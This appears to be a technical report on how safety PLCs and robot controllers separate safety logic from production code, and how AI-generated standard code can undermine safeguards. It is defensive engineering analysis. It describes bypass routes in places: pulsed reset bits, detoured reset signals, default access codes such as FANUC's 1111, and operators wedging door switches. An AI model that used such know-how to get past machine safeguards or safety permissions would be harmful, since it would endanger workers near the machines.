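A Rockwell engineer can put the whole safety application into a locked state. The lock covers the safety task, its programs, routines and tags, the safety inputs and outputs, and the signature. Together with the signature, it gives a running GuardLogix 5570 four possible states:

| Lock | Signature | Access to the safety program | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | None | Online edits and forcing allowed | Development only |
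| On | None | No edits or forcing until someone unlocks it | PL d |
| Off | Present | No edits or forcing until someone deletes the signature | PL e |
| On | Present | No edits or forcing until someone unlocks it and deletes the signature | PL e |

Forcing means overriding a signal by hand. An engineer who forces the door signal to "closed" can test the robot with the door open. This is useful during development, but it could kill someone if the engineer forgets to remove the force. The engineer must therefore remove all forces on safety signals before locking the controller or generating a signature.

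The highest level in the ratings requires the signature but not the lock, as Rockwell Automation states, and the passwords for locking and unlocking are optional. If a 5570 has a signature but no lock, anyone with access to it can delete the signature and start editing, though Rockwell Automation's *Safety Concept* limits this to people with the correct permission. Rockwell Automation's *History of Changes* lists a new section on restricting access to locking and unlocking in the March 2025 edition of the company's manual.

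The lock is most useful against a mistaken download. A locked controller with a signature accepts a project only if the signature, hardware series and operating system version all match. The project with the 5 s delay has a new signature, so the engineer has to unlock the controller before downloading it. The download then deletes the signature, and the engineer has to validate the application again. Engineers can edit the standard program online whether the lock is on or off.

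### Know-how protection and key switches

Know-how protection puts a password on a single block. Siemens offers it for safety blocks, and without the password nobody can view or modify the contents, even after logging in to the rest of the safety program. Machine builders use it to keep their methods secret, but it also prevents changes to an accepted block. Rockwell has a similar seal for its Add-On Instructions, which are reusable blocks that engineers write themselves.

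Who can change the door delay depends on where the number is stored. If the 0.5 s is written inside the protected block, an engineer needs the block's password to change it. But reusable blocks usually take such values from outside, so that the same block can serve several doors. Anyone with the project password can then connect 5 s to the block's input without changing the block itself. On the older Siemens controllers, recompiling the program can also change how the block works, because it can bring in a new version of an instruction the block uses. The block's signature will show that something has changed.

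A key switch is a physical control on the front of the controller. Rockwell's has positions for running, programming and remote operation. In the remote position, the engineering tool can select the mode. While the key is in the RUN position, nobody can lock or unlock the safety application, and an engineer who is online can't delete the signature. Someone has to turn the key by hand, so an intruder can't turn it over the network, even with a stolen password.

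The key switch is a strong physical barrier, but it doesn't protect the controller if someone leaves it in the wrong position. In 2017, attackers used malware now known as Triton against a safety controller at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Someone had left the controller's key switch in program mode, so the controller could accept new code over the network.

A switch that stops the controller is no substitute for a safety function. Siemens warns that its STOP mode is not safety-related, because someone at a computer can easily revoke it, even by accident. If a technician enters a robot cell because the controller is in STOP, someone could restart the controller while the technician is inside.

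### Changing the door delay

On a Siemens controller, the engineer opens the project, enters the project password, replaces 0.5 s with 5 s and compiles. The software and collective signatures change, and the other two stay the same. The engineer needs the controller password to download the compiled program. In normal safety mode, the controller must also be in STOP, so the robot and conveyor stop. Siemens has a commissioning mode for changing the safety program while the controller runs, but it works only if the project allows engineers to disable safety mode. Before acceptance, someone has to check that the project doesn't allow this.

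When the controller goes back to RUN, the safety program's data generally return to their starting values, and the fail-safe modules restart automatically. If the machine must not start up on its own, Siemens requires the safety program to keep the outputs off until a person acknowledges the restart. In the robot cell, a person does this by pressing the reset button.

The engineer then checks that the collective signature is the same in the controller, the project and the safety summary, a document that the tool generates for acceptance. A match shows that the download worked. To find out what changed, the engineer compares the new project with the last accepted one. The comparison should show changes only in the guard-door logic. Siemens requires the engineer to look for unintended changes as well as confirm the intended one.

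Next, the engineer does an impact analysis to find out what else the change affects. Parts that nobody edited can need a new test. If the emergency stop uses the same timer, for example, it now takes 5 s to cut the power too, although its own logic is unchanged. The engineer has to test every affected part. For the guard door, that means opening it with the robot at full speed and measuring how long the power stays on and how long the robot takes to stop. The engineer also has to check the door's distance from the robot, which is almost certainly too short now because someone can walk 8 m before the power goes off. The wiring needs no new test, since no module or address has changed.

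So the process should reject this change, but only at the impact analysis and the test, because every earlier step succeeds. The passwords are correct, the program compiles, and the signatures match.

To change a door delay on a GuardLogix 5570, the engineer turns the key out of RUN, unlocks the controller (with a password if the plant has set one) and deletes the signature. The engineer can then edit the delay online, while the machine is running. Rockwell Automation advises limiting online edits to minor changes, such as changes to setpoints. A door delay is a setpoint, so even making it ten times longer looks minor. The safety program stays unlocked and unsigned until the work is finished, and during that time the plant must protect people in another way, such as by keeping everyone out of the cell.

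Production has to stop before the engineer can generate a new signature, because the controller must be in Program mode. The controller must also be unlocked and have no forces or unfinished edits. The engineer records the new value, compares the program in the controller with the tested project, and tests at least all the software the change affects. For SIL 3 under IEC 61508, an independent third party must also certify the system. The engineer can then lock the controller again.

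Changing the conveyor speed instead would involve almost none of this. The engineer needs no safety password, the signature stays the same, and on a Rockwell controller production can resume without a new validation if the online edits affect only standard routines. The engineer must still make sure that the change is acceptable for the safety program, both in its timing and in the values that pass between the two programs, although no password or signature enforces this.

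### Who made the change

Six months later, an inspector finds the 5 s delay and wants to know who added it. The signature shows that the program changed, and the password shows at most that whoever made the change knew it. If six engineers share the password, any of them could have added the delay.

Siemens offers two better sources of evidence. A plant can give named users the right to edit safety data, instead of using one password for each controller's safety program. The project can also keep a safety change history, which shows who changed or downloaded the safety program when several users work on the project. Siemens forbids engineers from using this history to detect changes, so the history can't replace the signature. Rockwell's manual requires engineers to document the authorisation, impact analysis, execution and tests for every edit to the safety program. These records are good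 evidence among honest colleagues, but much weaker against someone who uses another person's account or doesn't fill in the form.

All of these mechanisms depend on the password holder being competent and accountable. Rockwell Automation assumes in its safety concept that the people who create, operate and maintain the application are fully qualified, specially trained and experienced in safety systems. Anyone who edits the program takes on the central responsibility for safety while the changes are in progress. Siemens likewise restricts its products to qualified people who can recognise risks. Rockwell Automation's *GuardLogix 5580 and Compact GuardLogix 5380 Controller Systems Safety Reference Manual* makes the plant responsible for access control and password handling.

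The engineering tool can check the password but none of these qualities, so the plant has to make sure that only suitable people know the password. Siemens warns that if automation tools save the controller password or enter it automatically, the safety data may no longer be protected against unintentional changes. A script with a saved password can load the 5 s delay as easily as the engineer can, but it has no training and can't be held responsible if someone gets hurt.

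## What the standard program can still do to safety

A plant can keep both safety passwords away from whoever, or whatever, writes the conveyor code. It is tempting to conclude that the conveyor code then can't hurt anyone. That conclusion needs four claims to be true:

- Standard code cannot write safety data.
- Every hazard has a safety function.
- No safety function relies on standard data.
- People leave the safeguards in place.

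A current safety PLC almost guarantees that standard code cannot write safety data. Whether the other claims hold depends on the machine, how an engineer connected the two programs, and what people do when the machine keeps stopping.

### Writing safety data

Siemens sets out what each program may read and write:

| Data | Standard program | Safety program |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data blocks | Read | Read and write |
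| Standard data blocks | Read and write | Read or write, but not both for one variable |
| Inputs from fail-safe modules | Read | Read |
| Outputs to fail-safe modules | Read | Write |
| Inputs from ordinary modules | Read and write | Read |

When a program writes to an input, it changes the controller's copy of that input in memory. This will matter for the reset button.

A mistake in the standard program can still break these rules. The program can calculate a memory address while it runs, and a wrong address can make it overwrite safety data. Siemens lists such pointers among the causes of controller stops. Coded processing detects the damage and the controller stops, so the plant loses production but nobody gets hurt.

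On a GuardLogix, standard code can read controller-wide safety tags, but only safety logic can write them. Standard code can't access the tags of an individual safety program. The protection is weaker during development. Rockwell Automation's *GuardLogix 5570 and Compact GuardLogix 5370* (2024) describes the safety memory of a running controller with no lock or signature as isolated but unprotected. If generated code is tested on such a controller, the memory may not reject a stray write.

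### Hazards outside the safety program

Designers control some hazards with a safety function and others with a fence or by relying on the machine's normal behavior. If standard code opens the robot's gripper in mid-swing, a heavy part may fly over the fence. The door switch and the emergency stop still work, but they can't stop a part that is already in the air.

Standard code can also weaken a safety function by changing how the machine runs. Suppose the conveyor takes 0.3 s to stop, and the engineer used that time to decide how far away to put the guard door. Generated code then doubles the belt speed. If the brake slows the belt at the same rate as before, the belt takes 0.6 s to stop and travels four times as far. Someone walking in at 1.6 m/s gets 0.48 m closer than before by the time it stops. The safety signature stays the same, and nothing prevents the change unless the safety program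 or the drive monitors the speed.

Automatic restart is more awkward, because here a protective behaviour sits in the standard program on purpose. Safety standards require that resetting a safety function doesn't by itself restart the machine. Where the safety outputs also switch the machine on and off for production, Siemens recommends an interlock in the standard program. For the conveyor it could look like this:

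`ConveyorRun := (StartPressed OR ConveyorRun) AND SafetyRelease`

After someone presses start, the line keeps `ConveyorRun` at 1. When the guard door opens, the release from the safety program drops to 0, which sets `ConveyorRun` to 0, and the conveyor waits for a new start command. A generator asked to simplify this line might well remove `SafetyRelease`, since the conveyor has no power without the release. `ConveyorRun` would then stay at 1 while the door is open, and the conveyor would start as soon as someone pressed reset. A designer can prevent this by requiring a new start command in the safety program too.

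### How values cross between the programs

Siemens concedes that the two programs can't be completely separate. The operator screen needs the state of the doors, and the safety program needs operational information, such as whether a motor should be on for production.

Siemens recommends one data block for each direction of data exchange between the standard program and the safety program. The standard program writes to `DataToSafety`, and the safety program writes to `DataFromSafety`. The safety program should pass out raw states, such as "door open", and leave it to standard code to control lamps and generate messages from them. An engineer can then change the lamp logic without changing the accepted safety code.

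Rockwell controllers use tag mapping to pass standard data to the safety program. The engineer pairs a standard tag with a safety tag, and the controller copies the standard tag's value into safety memory at the start of each run of the safety task. Rockwell Automation warns that the value is still not safety data after it is copied into a safety tag, and that standard data must never directly control a safety output. Phoenix Contact avoids labeling such data as safety data. According to PLCnext's *Exchanging Data between Controller and Safety PLC*, exchange variables are always standard variables, even on the safety PLC's side.

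What should the safety program do with a value it can't trust? Siemens requires a plausibility check suited to the process, and gives three examples:

- Compare the value with an upper or lower limit.
- Let the value switch a motor off but never on.
- Let it switch the motor on only in combination with conditions that come from safety signals.

Siemens adds that not every value from the standard program has a simple enough check. A speed is easy to check because any value above the limit is wrong, whatever its source. A reset is hard to check because the safety program receives the same 1 whether a person presses the button or a line of code sets the variable.

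Whether a safety function relies on standard data depends on which signal it reads. A request to run the conveyor is harmless if it can only add a condition for running, but a reset or a mode signal can restore power or turn off a protection.

### What the interface password protects

Siemens' *Safety Programming Guideline* (2017) noted that the safety program's access permission did not cover shared standard data blocks. A programmer could therefore change one without the safety password, even though the change meant compiling the safety program again. Since version 16, TIA Portal has prompted for the safety password when someone edits a standard block that the safety program reads or writes.

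An engineer can protect the interface further with a fail-safe user-defined data type (F-UDT), a template that defines exactly which variables a data block contains, including their names and types. Only someone with the safety password can change the template.

Protecting `DataToSafety` prevents a common problem. If a generator adds a variable such as `PartCount` to the unprotected block, the safety program becomes inconsistent. An engineer has to compile it again, and the controller must go to STOP for the next download. According to Siemens, the collective signature returns to its original value after the compilation, so it wouldn't show that the interface had changed.

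Neither the template nor the prompt restricts the values that standard code writes to `DataToSafety`. The code can still set `DataToSafety.Reset` to 1, and the programmer doesn't need a safety password to write or download that line.

An engineer halfway through a job with a code generator may answer the prompt as a routine step, which leaves the safety program open for the rest of the session. It is better to treat the prompt as a sign that the generated change has gone beyond production code, and to reject the change.

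The safety summary is more useful to reviewers than the prompt. It lists the standard variables that the safety program evaluates, so a reviewer can ask what happens if each one is wrong. The list leaves out variables inside know-how-protected blocks, whose authors must have built in the checks already.

### Reset, mode selection and muting

Siemens advises engineers to read reset buttons and mode switches directly in the safety program, not through standard code. The risk assessment determines which button may reset which safety function, so assigning the robot cell's reset to a different button should change the signature and lead to a new assessment and acceptance.

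With a direct connection, it does. The safety program names the input, so choosing a different input changes the safety program. With a detour, the safety program reads `DataToSafety.Reset`, and a line of standard code decides what goes into it:

`DataToSafety.Reset := ResetButton`

Someone can replace `ResetButton` with a button at the far end of the hall, or with a timer. The safety program still contains the same instruction to read `DataToSafety.Reset`, so its signature stays the same.

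Siemens' *Programmierleitfaden Safety für SIMATIC S7-1200/1500* (2024), a newer edition of the programming guideline, keeps both this advice and an exception to it. Companies that build series or modular machines may take the detour so that they can reuse one safety program with different hardware, but the signature then can't reveal a wrong connection. This trade-off is reasonable if the same few people write both programs, but it looks much worse if a generator rewrites the standard program every week.

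Even with a direct connection, the standard program may overwrite the controller's copy of the reset button input if the button is on an ordinary input module, as it is in the robot cell. Siemens' access rules allow standard code to set `ResetButton` to 1, although this would be strange to program outside a test, and the safety program would then read the button as pressed. Connecting the button to a fail-safe input module prevents this, because standard code may not write to those inputs.

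Mode selection is easier to make robust. Siemens recommends joining the functions that are always active with AND, and using OR only between functions that belong to different modes. For the robot cell this gives:

`Power := StopReleased AND ((Auto AND DoorClosed) OR (Setup AND EnablingSwitch))`

The enabling switch is the button the technician holds down in setup mode. Each side of the OR contains a safety signal, so no mode bit can turn the power on by itself.

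Muting means suspending a protective device automatically for a short time. When parts enter the cell through a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when something breaks them, the curtain has to ignore a part but still react to a person. Siemens and Rockwell both supply muting functions for the safety program, and Rockwell's work with two or four sensors. Safety logic that reads several sensors can check that they respond in the order and time that a passing part would cause. It can't do this if it relies on a single `PartComing` bit from the standard program, and if generated code sets that bit and never clears it, the opening stays unguarded.

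### Operator panels

An operator panel is a screen from which people run the machine. Its signals aren't safety-related, but Siemens's ACK_OP block lets the panel reset a safety function. The panel must send the number 6 and then, within one minute, an identification number from 9 to 30,000, each for exactly one cycle. Siemens forbids triggering both steps with one action.

A faulty panel is unlikely to send 6 and then the identification number by chance, so the two steps protect well against random faults. But the numbers arrive in a standard variable, which standard code can also write, so the steps give little protection against code written to get past them. A few lines could send both numbers, and a generator asked to "make reset work with one key" might produce them. Siemens prohibits the result, but no signature would reveal it, because signatures don't depend on the panel's configuration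 or the choice of variable.

Changing a safety value from a panel takes more work on a GuardLogix. The panel has to send the new value twice, to two tags and with two commands. The safety logic checks that the two values match and are within limits, and the panel displays both. A trained operator then compares them and confirms the change. Rockwell Automation makes that operator responsible for its effect. The operator's check is needed because a faulty line of standard code could write the same wrong number to both tags, and the automatic checks would accept it if it were within the limits.

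### Two mistakes in the robot cell

A plant uses an AI code generator to improve the cell's standard program so that the screen shows setup mode and production resumes automatically after a jam. The generated code contains two mistakes. It sets the setup bit when a technician starts work but never clears it, and it pulses the reset bit once a second whenever the cell is stopped.

In the badly designed cell, both bits go through `DataToSafety`, and the safety program evaluates the door like this:

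`DoorOK := DoorClosed OR DataToSafety.Setup`

In the well-designed cell, the reset button and the mode switch are connected to fail-safe inputs. The safety program reads them directly and uses the mode logic with the enabling switch.

| Mistake | Badly designed interface | Well-designed interface |
|---|---|---|
| Setup bit stays on during production | Someone opens the door and the robot keeps running | The open door cuts the power |
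| Reset bit pulses every second | The door swings shut behind someone and the power returns | The power stays off until a person presses reset |

The second mistake can cause an accident without any unlikely coincidence. If an operator enters the fenced area to free a part and the door falls shut, the safety program detects a closed door and a released emergency stop, receives a reset within a second, and restores the power. The standard program then resumes production, as the plant requested, and the robot moves while the operator is still inside the fence.

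A latch wouldn't have helped. Rockwell Automation's tag mapping example shows a circuit that reacts only when a standard value changes from 0 to 1, so that an input stuck at 1 can't restart the machine. But a pulsing bit makes that change every second, so the circuit would keep reacting to it.

The good interface doesn't remove every risk either. Suppose the mode switch is in the setup position but the standard program runs as if the cell were in production. A technician stands at the open door and holds the enabling switch, so the safety program correctly allows power. The standard program may then command a movement at full production speed. Only a speed limit outside the standard program's control can keep the robot slow.

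The safety program did not change in either cell, so the safety signature still matches the acceptance record, and the controller reports no fault. A door test before the update would have passed. To find the mistakes in the badly designed cell, someone would have to repeat the door and reset tests after the production code changed, and an unchanged signature gives no reason to repeat them.

### When a value changes between the two passes

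Mistakes at the interface can also stop the machine unnecessarily. If a value from the standard program changes between the two passes of a Siemens controller's coded processing, the results disagree even though the hardware has no fault.

In the line `Power := DoorClosed AND Request`, the request comes from the operator panel. If the door is closed and the request is 0, the first pass gives 0. If the panel then changes the request to 1 before the second pass, the complements of both inputs are 0, so the transformed result is also 0. The controller stops because the two results are equal instead of opposite.

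According to Siemens, "data corruption" most often happens when the standard program or an external device writes a value while the safety program is reading it. Panels are a typical source of these writes because communication has a higher priority than the safety program by default. Ordinary conveyor code can't interrupt the safety program, but generated code can if it runs in a high-priority interrupt block.

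These stops are hard to trace, and a short test could easily miss them, because they depend on timing. If the safety program runs every 30 ms and the two readings of a value are 2 ms apart, about one change in 15 falls between the readings. If an operator changes the value 30 times per shift, and each change affects the result, the cell stops about twice per shift, apparently at random.

To keep the values from changing while the safety program runs, the 2024 guideline adds a third data block, and a short routine copies the incoming values into it just before each run. That routine is standard code, so a plant should not let AI code generators write or change it. Rockwell's mapped tags don't need such a routine, because the controller copies them once at the start of the safety task and they can't change during the run.

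A bad value from the standard program can also stop a Siemens controller without any timing fault. If the safety program divides by that value and it is 0, the controller goes to STOP unless the safety program handles division by zero.

### What repeated stops do to people

Each of these stops is safe in itself, but someone then has to find out what happened, open the guard door, clear a half-finished cycle and restart the machine. After the fifth stop, an operator may permanently fit a spare actuator (the part on the door that the switch detects) into the switch. The safety program then reads the door as closed even when it is open, so the door no longer protects anyone, although the program runs correctly and its signature matches.

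People often defeat safeguards. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* surveyed 839 people, mostly occupational safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that safeguards were out of action on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. In wood and metal companies, the figure was 39.6%. Movable guards such as the robot cell's door had the worst result, with 45.4% of respondents reporting that people defeat them frequently or permanently. The figure was 14.9% for protective devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

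In the DGUV survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance among the tasks that most often lead people to defeat safeguards, ahead of setup and adjustment at 52.1% and repair at 51.1%. A controller that stops at random creates more troubleshooting and fault clearance. DGUV didn't ask what had caused the faults, so the survey can't show that bad standard code leads to bypassed doors, but that is a fairly small inference from the results.

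The percentages are estimates by people who chose to take part, many of whom DGUV reached through trade fairs, seminars and social media. The survey report also contains at least one error, because it attributes every tolerant answer, 18.6% of the total, to people from small companies, who made up only 14% of respondents. An earlier study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), used a similar method and found a problem of similar size. It drew on a survey of about 1,000 safety experts and an examination of about 200 machines. According to DGUV, the experts estimated that at least 37% of machines were affected. The lower recent figure may reflect real progress, and 57.3% of the later respondents thought that the practice had declined over ten years.

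Just over half of the respondents in DGUV's survey knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard, and 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's own staff defeat one. The accident rate was 36.8% where superiors tolerated the practice and 17.9% where they didn't. Tolerant companies may also be careless in other ways, so tolerance may not explain the whole difference. EUROGIP's *GERMANY*, a news item on the same survey, reports about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from manipulated safeguards.

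An operator who has to clear the same false stop twice a shift does so about 500 times in a year of 250 working days, and each time has a reason to wedge the door switch. A plant that uses generated standard code therefore has a safety reason to count unexplained stops and to check the door switches when the count rises. It also has to fix the code quickly.

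## Robot programs and robot safety settings

The robot in the cell has its own controller, and robot makers separate safety from production a little differently from PLC makers. The motion program, which controls where the arm goes, how fast it moves and when the gripper opens, is ordinary code in the maker's own language: RAPID for ABB, KRL for KUKA, URScript for Universal Robots and TP for FANUC. The safety configuration is a set of limits on things like speed, force and position, including one that the technician at the open door depends on in setup mode. A separate part of the controller enforces these limits regardless of the motion program. Most of the configuration is numbers entered in a form, though ABB and FANUC also let engineers add some safety logic.

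### How the controller enforces a limit

ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025) describes the company's SafeMove system. The main computer calculates where each motor should be and sends the result to the motor drives and a safety controller at the same time. The drives report where the motors actually are. The safety controller, which has two processors working in parallel, stops the robot if the ordered and actual positions differ too much. It also compares the robot's position and speed with the limits.

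The first comparison detects a faulty drive but not a bad program, because a working robot follows a bad program accurately and the two positions match. The limits can detect a bad program if somebody chose them independently of that program.

An engineer can limit the speed of the tool, the elbow and chosen points on the tool, as well as the speed and angle of each axis and the tilt of the tool. The engineer can also define up to 16 zones that the arm must stay inside or outside. For most limits, the engineer chooses what happens when the robot breaks them. A category 0 stop cuts the motor power at once and applies the brakes, so the arm may leave its path. A category 1 stop brakes the arm along its path under power and then cuts the power. The engineer can also choose to trigger only an output signal, so a configured limit doesn't always stop the robot.

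FANUC's equivalent is Dual Check Safety, or DCS. According to FANUC's *Dual Check Safety Function Operator's Manual* (2012), two independent processors check the speed and position of the motors and cut their power through two separate channels. Both makers rate these limits at PL d and SIL 2, which is one level below what a cell needs if people enter it every few minutes. Both sell tool-speed limits for automatic operation as an option, so a plant should check that its robot has this option before relying on it.

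A speed limit doesn't change with where people are, so the robot relies on the safety PLC, which can switch on a particular limit when the guard door opens. In ABB's system, the limit comes on when its activation signal is 0. The signals also drop to 0 if the network connection fails, which switches the limit on. ABB warns that a lost connection doesn't stop the robot by itself, so the engineer has to choose limits that stop it.

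### Changing a limit

Nobody edits the active limits on a FANUC robot directly. The controller keeps them in a separate area of memory, and engineers edit an ordinary copy. To raise a speed limit, an engineer:

1. Changes the number in the DCS menu, which triggers an alarm because the two copies now differ.
2. Presses "Apply" and enters a four-digit code.
3. Reads the copied values on a verification screen and confirms them.
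4. Switches the controller off and on again.
5. Tests the changed limit on the robot.

Loading a backup file doesn't require the code. If the file contains different safety settings, the old limits stay active, and the alarm normally keeps the robot from working until someone who knows the code resolves the difference. An agent that can load files could therefore halt production, but it couldn't raise the limit. FANUC says the alarm is only guidance for the operator, not a safety function, so the protection comes from the separate memory.

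The four-digit code has only 10,000 possible combinations, and its default is 1111. FANUC tells plants to change the default, but also lets them exempt chosen users from entering the code. The menu is still protected while the physical enable switch on the teach pendant, the robot's handheld control panel, is off.

On a Universal Robots arm, anyone can look at the limits but needs a password to change them, according to Universal Robots' *Safety Configuration*, which prints the default password. Universal Robots' *Preparing the Robot Safety Settings* gives the remaining steps: enter the new speed limit, apply it and restart. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect robot safety. A robot that still accepts the password from the manual would sit badly with that. (ABB's manual is from June 2025 but still cites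 the 2011 edition.)

ABB uses permissions for individual users. A user needs one permission to load a safety configuration or mark it as validated, and another to lock it, so a plant can require different people to do these steps. To validate a speed limit, an engineer runs a RAPID program that moves the robot slightly faster than the limit and checks that the robot stops. The robot can still run in automatic mode with an unlocked configuration, and the controller only displays a warning.

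### What the checksum covers

ABB's checksum covers the whole safety configuration. A plant can also define up to ten groups of settings, each with its own checksum, for example to keep the safety signals the same on every robot in a line. FANUC has a total signature number and three partial ones, for the basic setup, the position and speed limits, and the safety signals. FANUC's signatures are CRCs, so they are better at detecting accidental changes than forgery. They leave out the code numbers, so someone can change a code number without changing the signature.

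Like the signature of a safety PLC, these values stay the same even if a generator rewrites the entire motion program.

The safety PLC can compare the checksum of the robot's safety configuration with a stored value, so a person doesn't have to remember to check it. But on ABB robots, the PLC gets the checksum through a variable in RAPID, the language of the motion program. If generated code passed on a stored copy of the correct checksum instead of the current one, the comparison would succeed even if the safety configuration had changed. FANUC robots send their signature numbers through ordinary outputs, and FANUC warns engineers not to use the signature-change signal for safety purposes.

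### A program that asks for 1.5 m/s

Suppose a generator writes this line for the robot cell:

`MoveL PlacePos, v1500, z10, Gripper;`

It moves the gripper in a straight line to the place position at 1,500 mm/s. The safety configuration allows 250 mm/s.

On an ABB robot, the line may not cause a stop. The SafeMove Assistant function reads the limits while the controller plans the path, and by default it holds the speed to 240 mm/s, which is 96% of the limit. A move of 600 mm then takes 2.5 s instead of 0.4 s. This slows production, and the engineer may never find out that the program contains the wrong speed. ABB stresses that the Assistant is not a safety function. It also does not account for some late corrections to the path, so the robot is more likely to break a limit when it follows parts on a moving conveyor.

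Without the Assistant, the safety controller has to step in. ABB's orders a stop within 4 ms and FANUC's detects the violation within 8 ms by default. If the arm speeds up and brakes at 5 m/s², a figure chosen only for illustration, the results are:

| Limit applies | Maker | Speed when braking starts | Distance travelled past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | ABB | 0.27 m/s | 8 mm |
| Everywhere | FANUC | 0.29 m/s | 11 mm |
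| Only in a zone near the door | ABB | 1.5 m/s | 23 cm |
| Only in a zone near the door | FANUC | 1.5 m/s | 24 cm |

A speed limit that applies everywhere stops the arm while it is still speeding up, long before it reaches 1.5 m/s. If the limit applies only in a zone, the arm arrives at full speed and needs about a quarter of a metre to stop. The engineer has to add that stopping distance when drawing the zone, and a heavier load can increase the distance. A FANUC category 1 stop can also delay the power cut by up to two seconds.

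A trial run at reduced speed in manual mode would not have revealed the mistake, because ABB's controller keeps the tool at or below 250 mm/s in that mode. The stops begin in automatic mode. An operator can clear each one by pressing the motors-on button, but the program still contains `v1500`, so the robot stops at the same line in the next cycle. The right fix is to lower the speed in the program. Raising the speed limit in the safety settings would also end the stops, and a production manager may well prefer it, but on an ABB robot only someone with the safety permission can do that.

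### What the limits miss

A robot can injure someone without exceeding any limit. If it carries a knife at 200 mm/s, it stays within the speed limit, and force limits give little protection either. ABB offers them only on its collaborative robots, which are built to work next to people. Its aid for calculating safe contact speeds and forces can't be used for contact areas smaller than 1 cm², because the same force creates more pressure on a smaller area. A limit of 100 N permits that force on 1 cm² of skin, where the pressure is 1 N/mm², and also on a 1 mm² point, where it is 100 N/mm².

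A speed limit reduces how far a dropped part travels horizontally but doesn't prevent the drop. If the program opens the gripper 1 m above the floor, the part falls for 0.45 s. In that time it travels 11 cm horizontally if the robot was moving at 250 mm/s, or 68 cm at 1.5 m/s, and a 10 kg part hits a foot about equally hard at either speed. ABB tells engineers to design the application so that the robot can't accidentally drop a part. ABB's payload check won't detect a part that falls outside the zones where the robot is supposed to pick up or release parts.

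A wrong payload value is harder to notice. ABB's force limit calculates the forces expected on the arm and treats any remaining force as outside contact. By default, the calculation includes the tool but not the part in the gripper. Suppose the gripper holds a 5 kg part, which pulls down with 49 N, and then presses down on someone's hand. The hand pushes up, partly cancelling the part's weight. In this simple case, a limit of 100 N would trip only when the real force on the hand reached about 149 N. ABB therefore tells engineers to leave a margin for the part.

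ABB handles this better on one collaborative robot, the CRB 15000, where the safety controller checks the program's payload value. The RAPID program names the new payload with the `GripLoad` instruction and then lifts the part in a straight line. During the lift, the controller compares the measured joint torques with the expected torques for each of up to eight configured payloads. It accepts the program's value only if the measurements match. Siemens asks for this kind of plausibility check at the PLC's data interface, and ABB's is unusually good because it tests the value against physical measurements. The check can still fail if something else pushes on the arm during the lift or if the part isn't among the configured payloads.

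The safety limits can also contain the same mistake as the program. ABB's configuration tool can create safety functions from a simulated path, so an engineer does not have to draw the zones by hand. If the path comes from a generated program that swings the arm too close to the door, the new zone may allow that swing. The checksum will then identify a configuration with the same error as the program. Someone has to compare such limits with the risk assessment before accepting them.

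### Studies of generated robot programs

Many researchers have had language models write Python code that calls ready-made robot actions. *IMR-LLM* (2026), which plans work for several industrial robots at once, warns that such code may not fit a constrained industrial scene. Two recent projects worked with RAPID instead.

Fares and Herbold (2025), in *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, tested whether a smaller company could use a general model without training its own. They took 1,720 simple movement routines from the past projects of AKE Technologies, a German maker of production systems, and asked Llama 3.1 70B to edit them. A later paper, *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2026), gives the accuracy for each task:

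| Task | German prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Change an argument, such as the speed | 99.71% | 99.36% |
| Add a move at an offset from a position | 91.86% | 91.97% |
| Reverse the routine | 77.27% | 83.72% |

Across 1,720 routines, the best result leaves 5 wrong and the worst leaves 391. The researchers chose Llama 3.1 partly because AKE could run it on its own hardware and keep its code secret. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones should do better. The marking method is a more lasting problem. A rule-based program checked the edited text, so an edit could count as correct even if the requested speed was too high for the robot's safety configuration. The model received and returned only the routine, so it had no access to the safety settings.

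In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model much more access. It could search ABB's manual and 106 working examples, and it had 16 tools for RobotStudio, ABB's programming and simulation software. With these tools it could upload a program to a simulated controller, run it, read the error log and try again.

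Without the manual and examples, the model wrote five complete programs, but only one passed a check of its content. The others had faults such as invented instructions. With the manual and examples, all 21 programs had a valid structure. The full system also automatically reviews each program's content before the simulation. The researchers logged this review for ten programs, and it flagged four, for reasons that included unsafe motion patterns and excessive speed. These are small numbers from a single simulated cell, but they include the mistake in the `v1500` example, excessive speed.

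The simulation exposed faults that reading the code had missed. In one task, a suction gripper released 100 mm boxes correctly, but the program used the same release height for 200 mm boxes, which put the gripper's tip 60 mm inside the box. In another, the model had to stack 14 boxes in a pyramid. It succeeded on the first attempt with the shorter boxes. With the taller ones, two attempts failed because the robot couldn't reach some positions, and a third placed six boxes before a wrist joint went out of range. A later version placed all 14.

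Zhou and colleagues don't describe the robot's safety configuration, and they state that they did not validate integration with a safety PLC. The functions they list for the 16 tools don't include changing safety settings. But the model worked in RobotStudio, the same software engineers use to configure SafeMove's limits. On a real robot, ABB's user permissions would still prevent the model from changing those limits, unless it worked under the login of someone with permission to do so.

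The researchers could fairly easily have tested the programs against a safety configuration. SafeMove's configuration tool also works with simulated controllers and lists every violation since the last restart. They could have set a 250 mm/s limit, switched off SafeMove Assistant, and counted how many generated programs exceeded the limit.

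## How well language models write PLC code

If a robot program commands too high a speed, the safety configuration can slow or stop the arm. Most mistakes in a PLC's standard program are not limited in this way, so more depends on whether the code is correct. Language models now write PLC code that usually compiles, but how often it works depends heavily on the task. In tests published in 2026, GPT-5.5 got 84% of short program blocks right but succeeded in only 25% of cases where separate jobs had to share a machine. All of this was production code, and none of the main studies describes a task in which a model had to write a safety function.

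### From a requirement to a tested program

LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, two research systems from 2024, established the usual way of generating PLC code. Later systems use some version of these steps:

1. An engineer writes the requirement, such as "count the parts that reach the pick position", and lists the variables.
2. A search program finds relevant passages in the vendor's manuals and adds them to the prompt. This is called retrieval.
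3. The model writes the code.
4. The compiler checks the code, and the model corrects any errors, usually with a limit of two or three attempts.
5. A simulator runs the program with chosen inputs, or a model checker searches the states the program can reach for one that breaks a stated rule.

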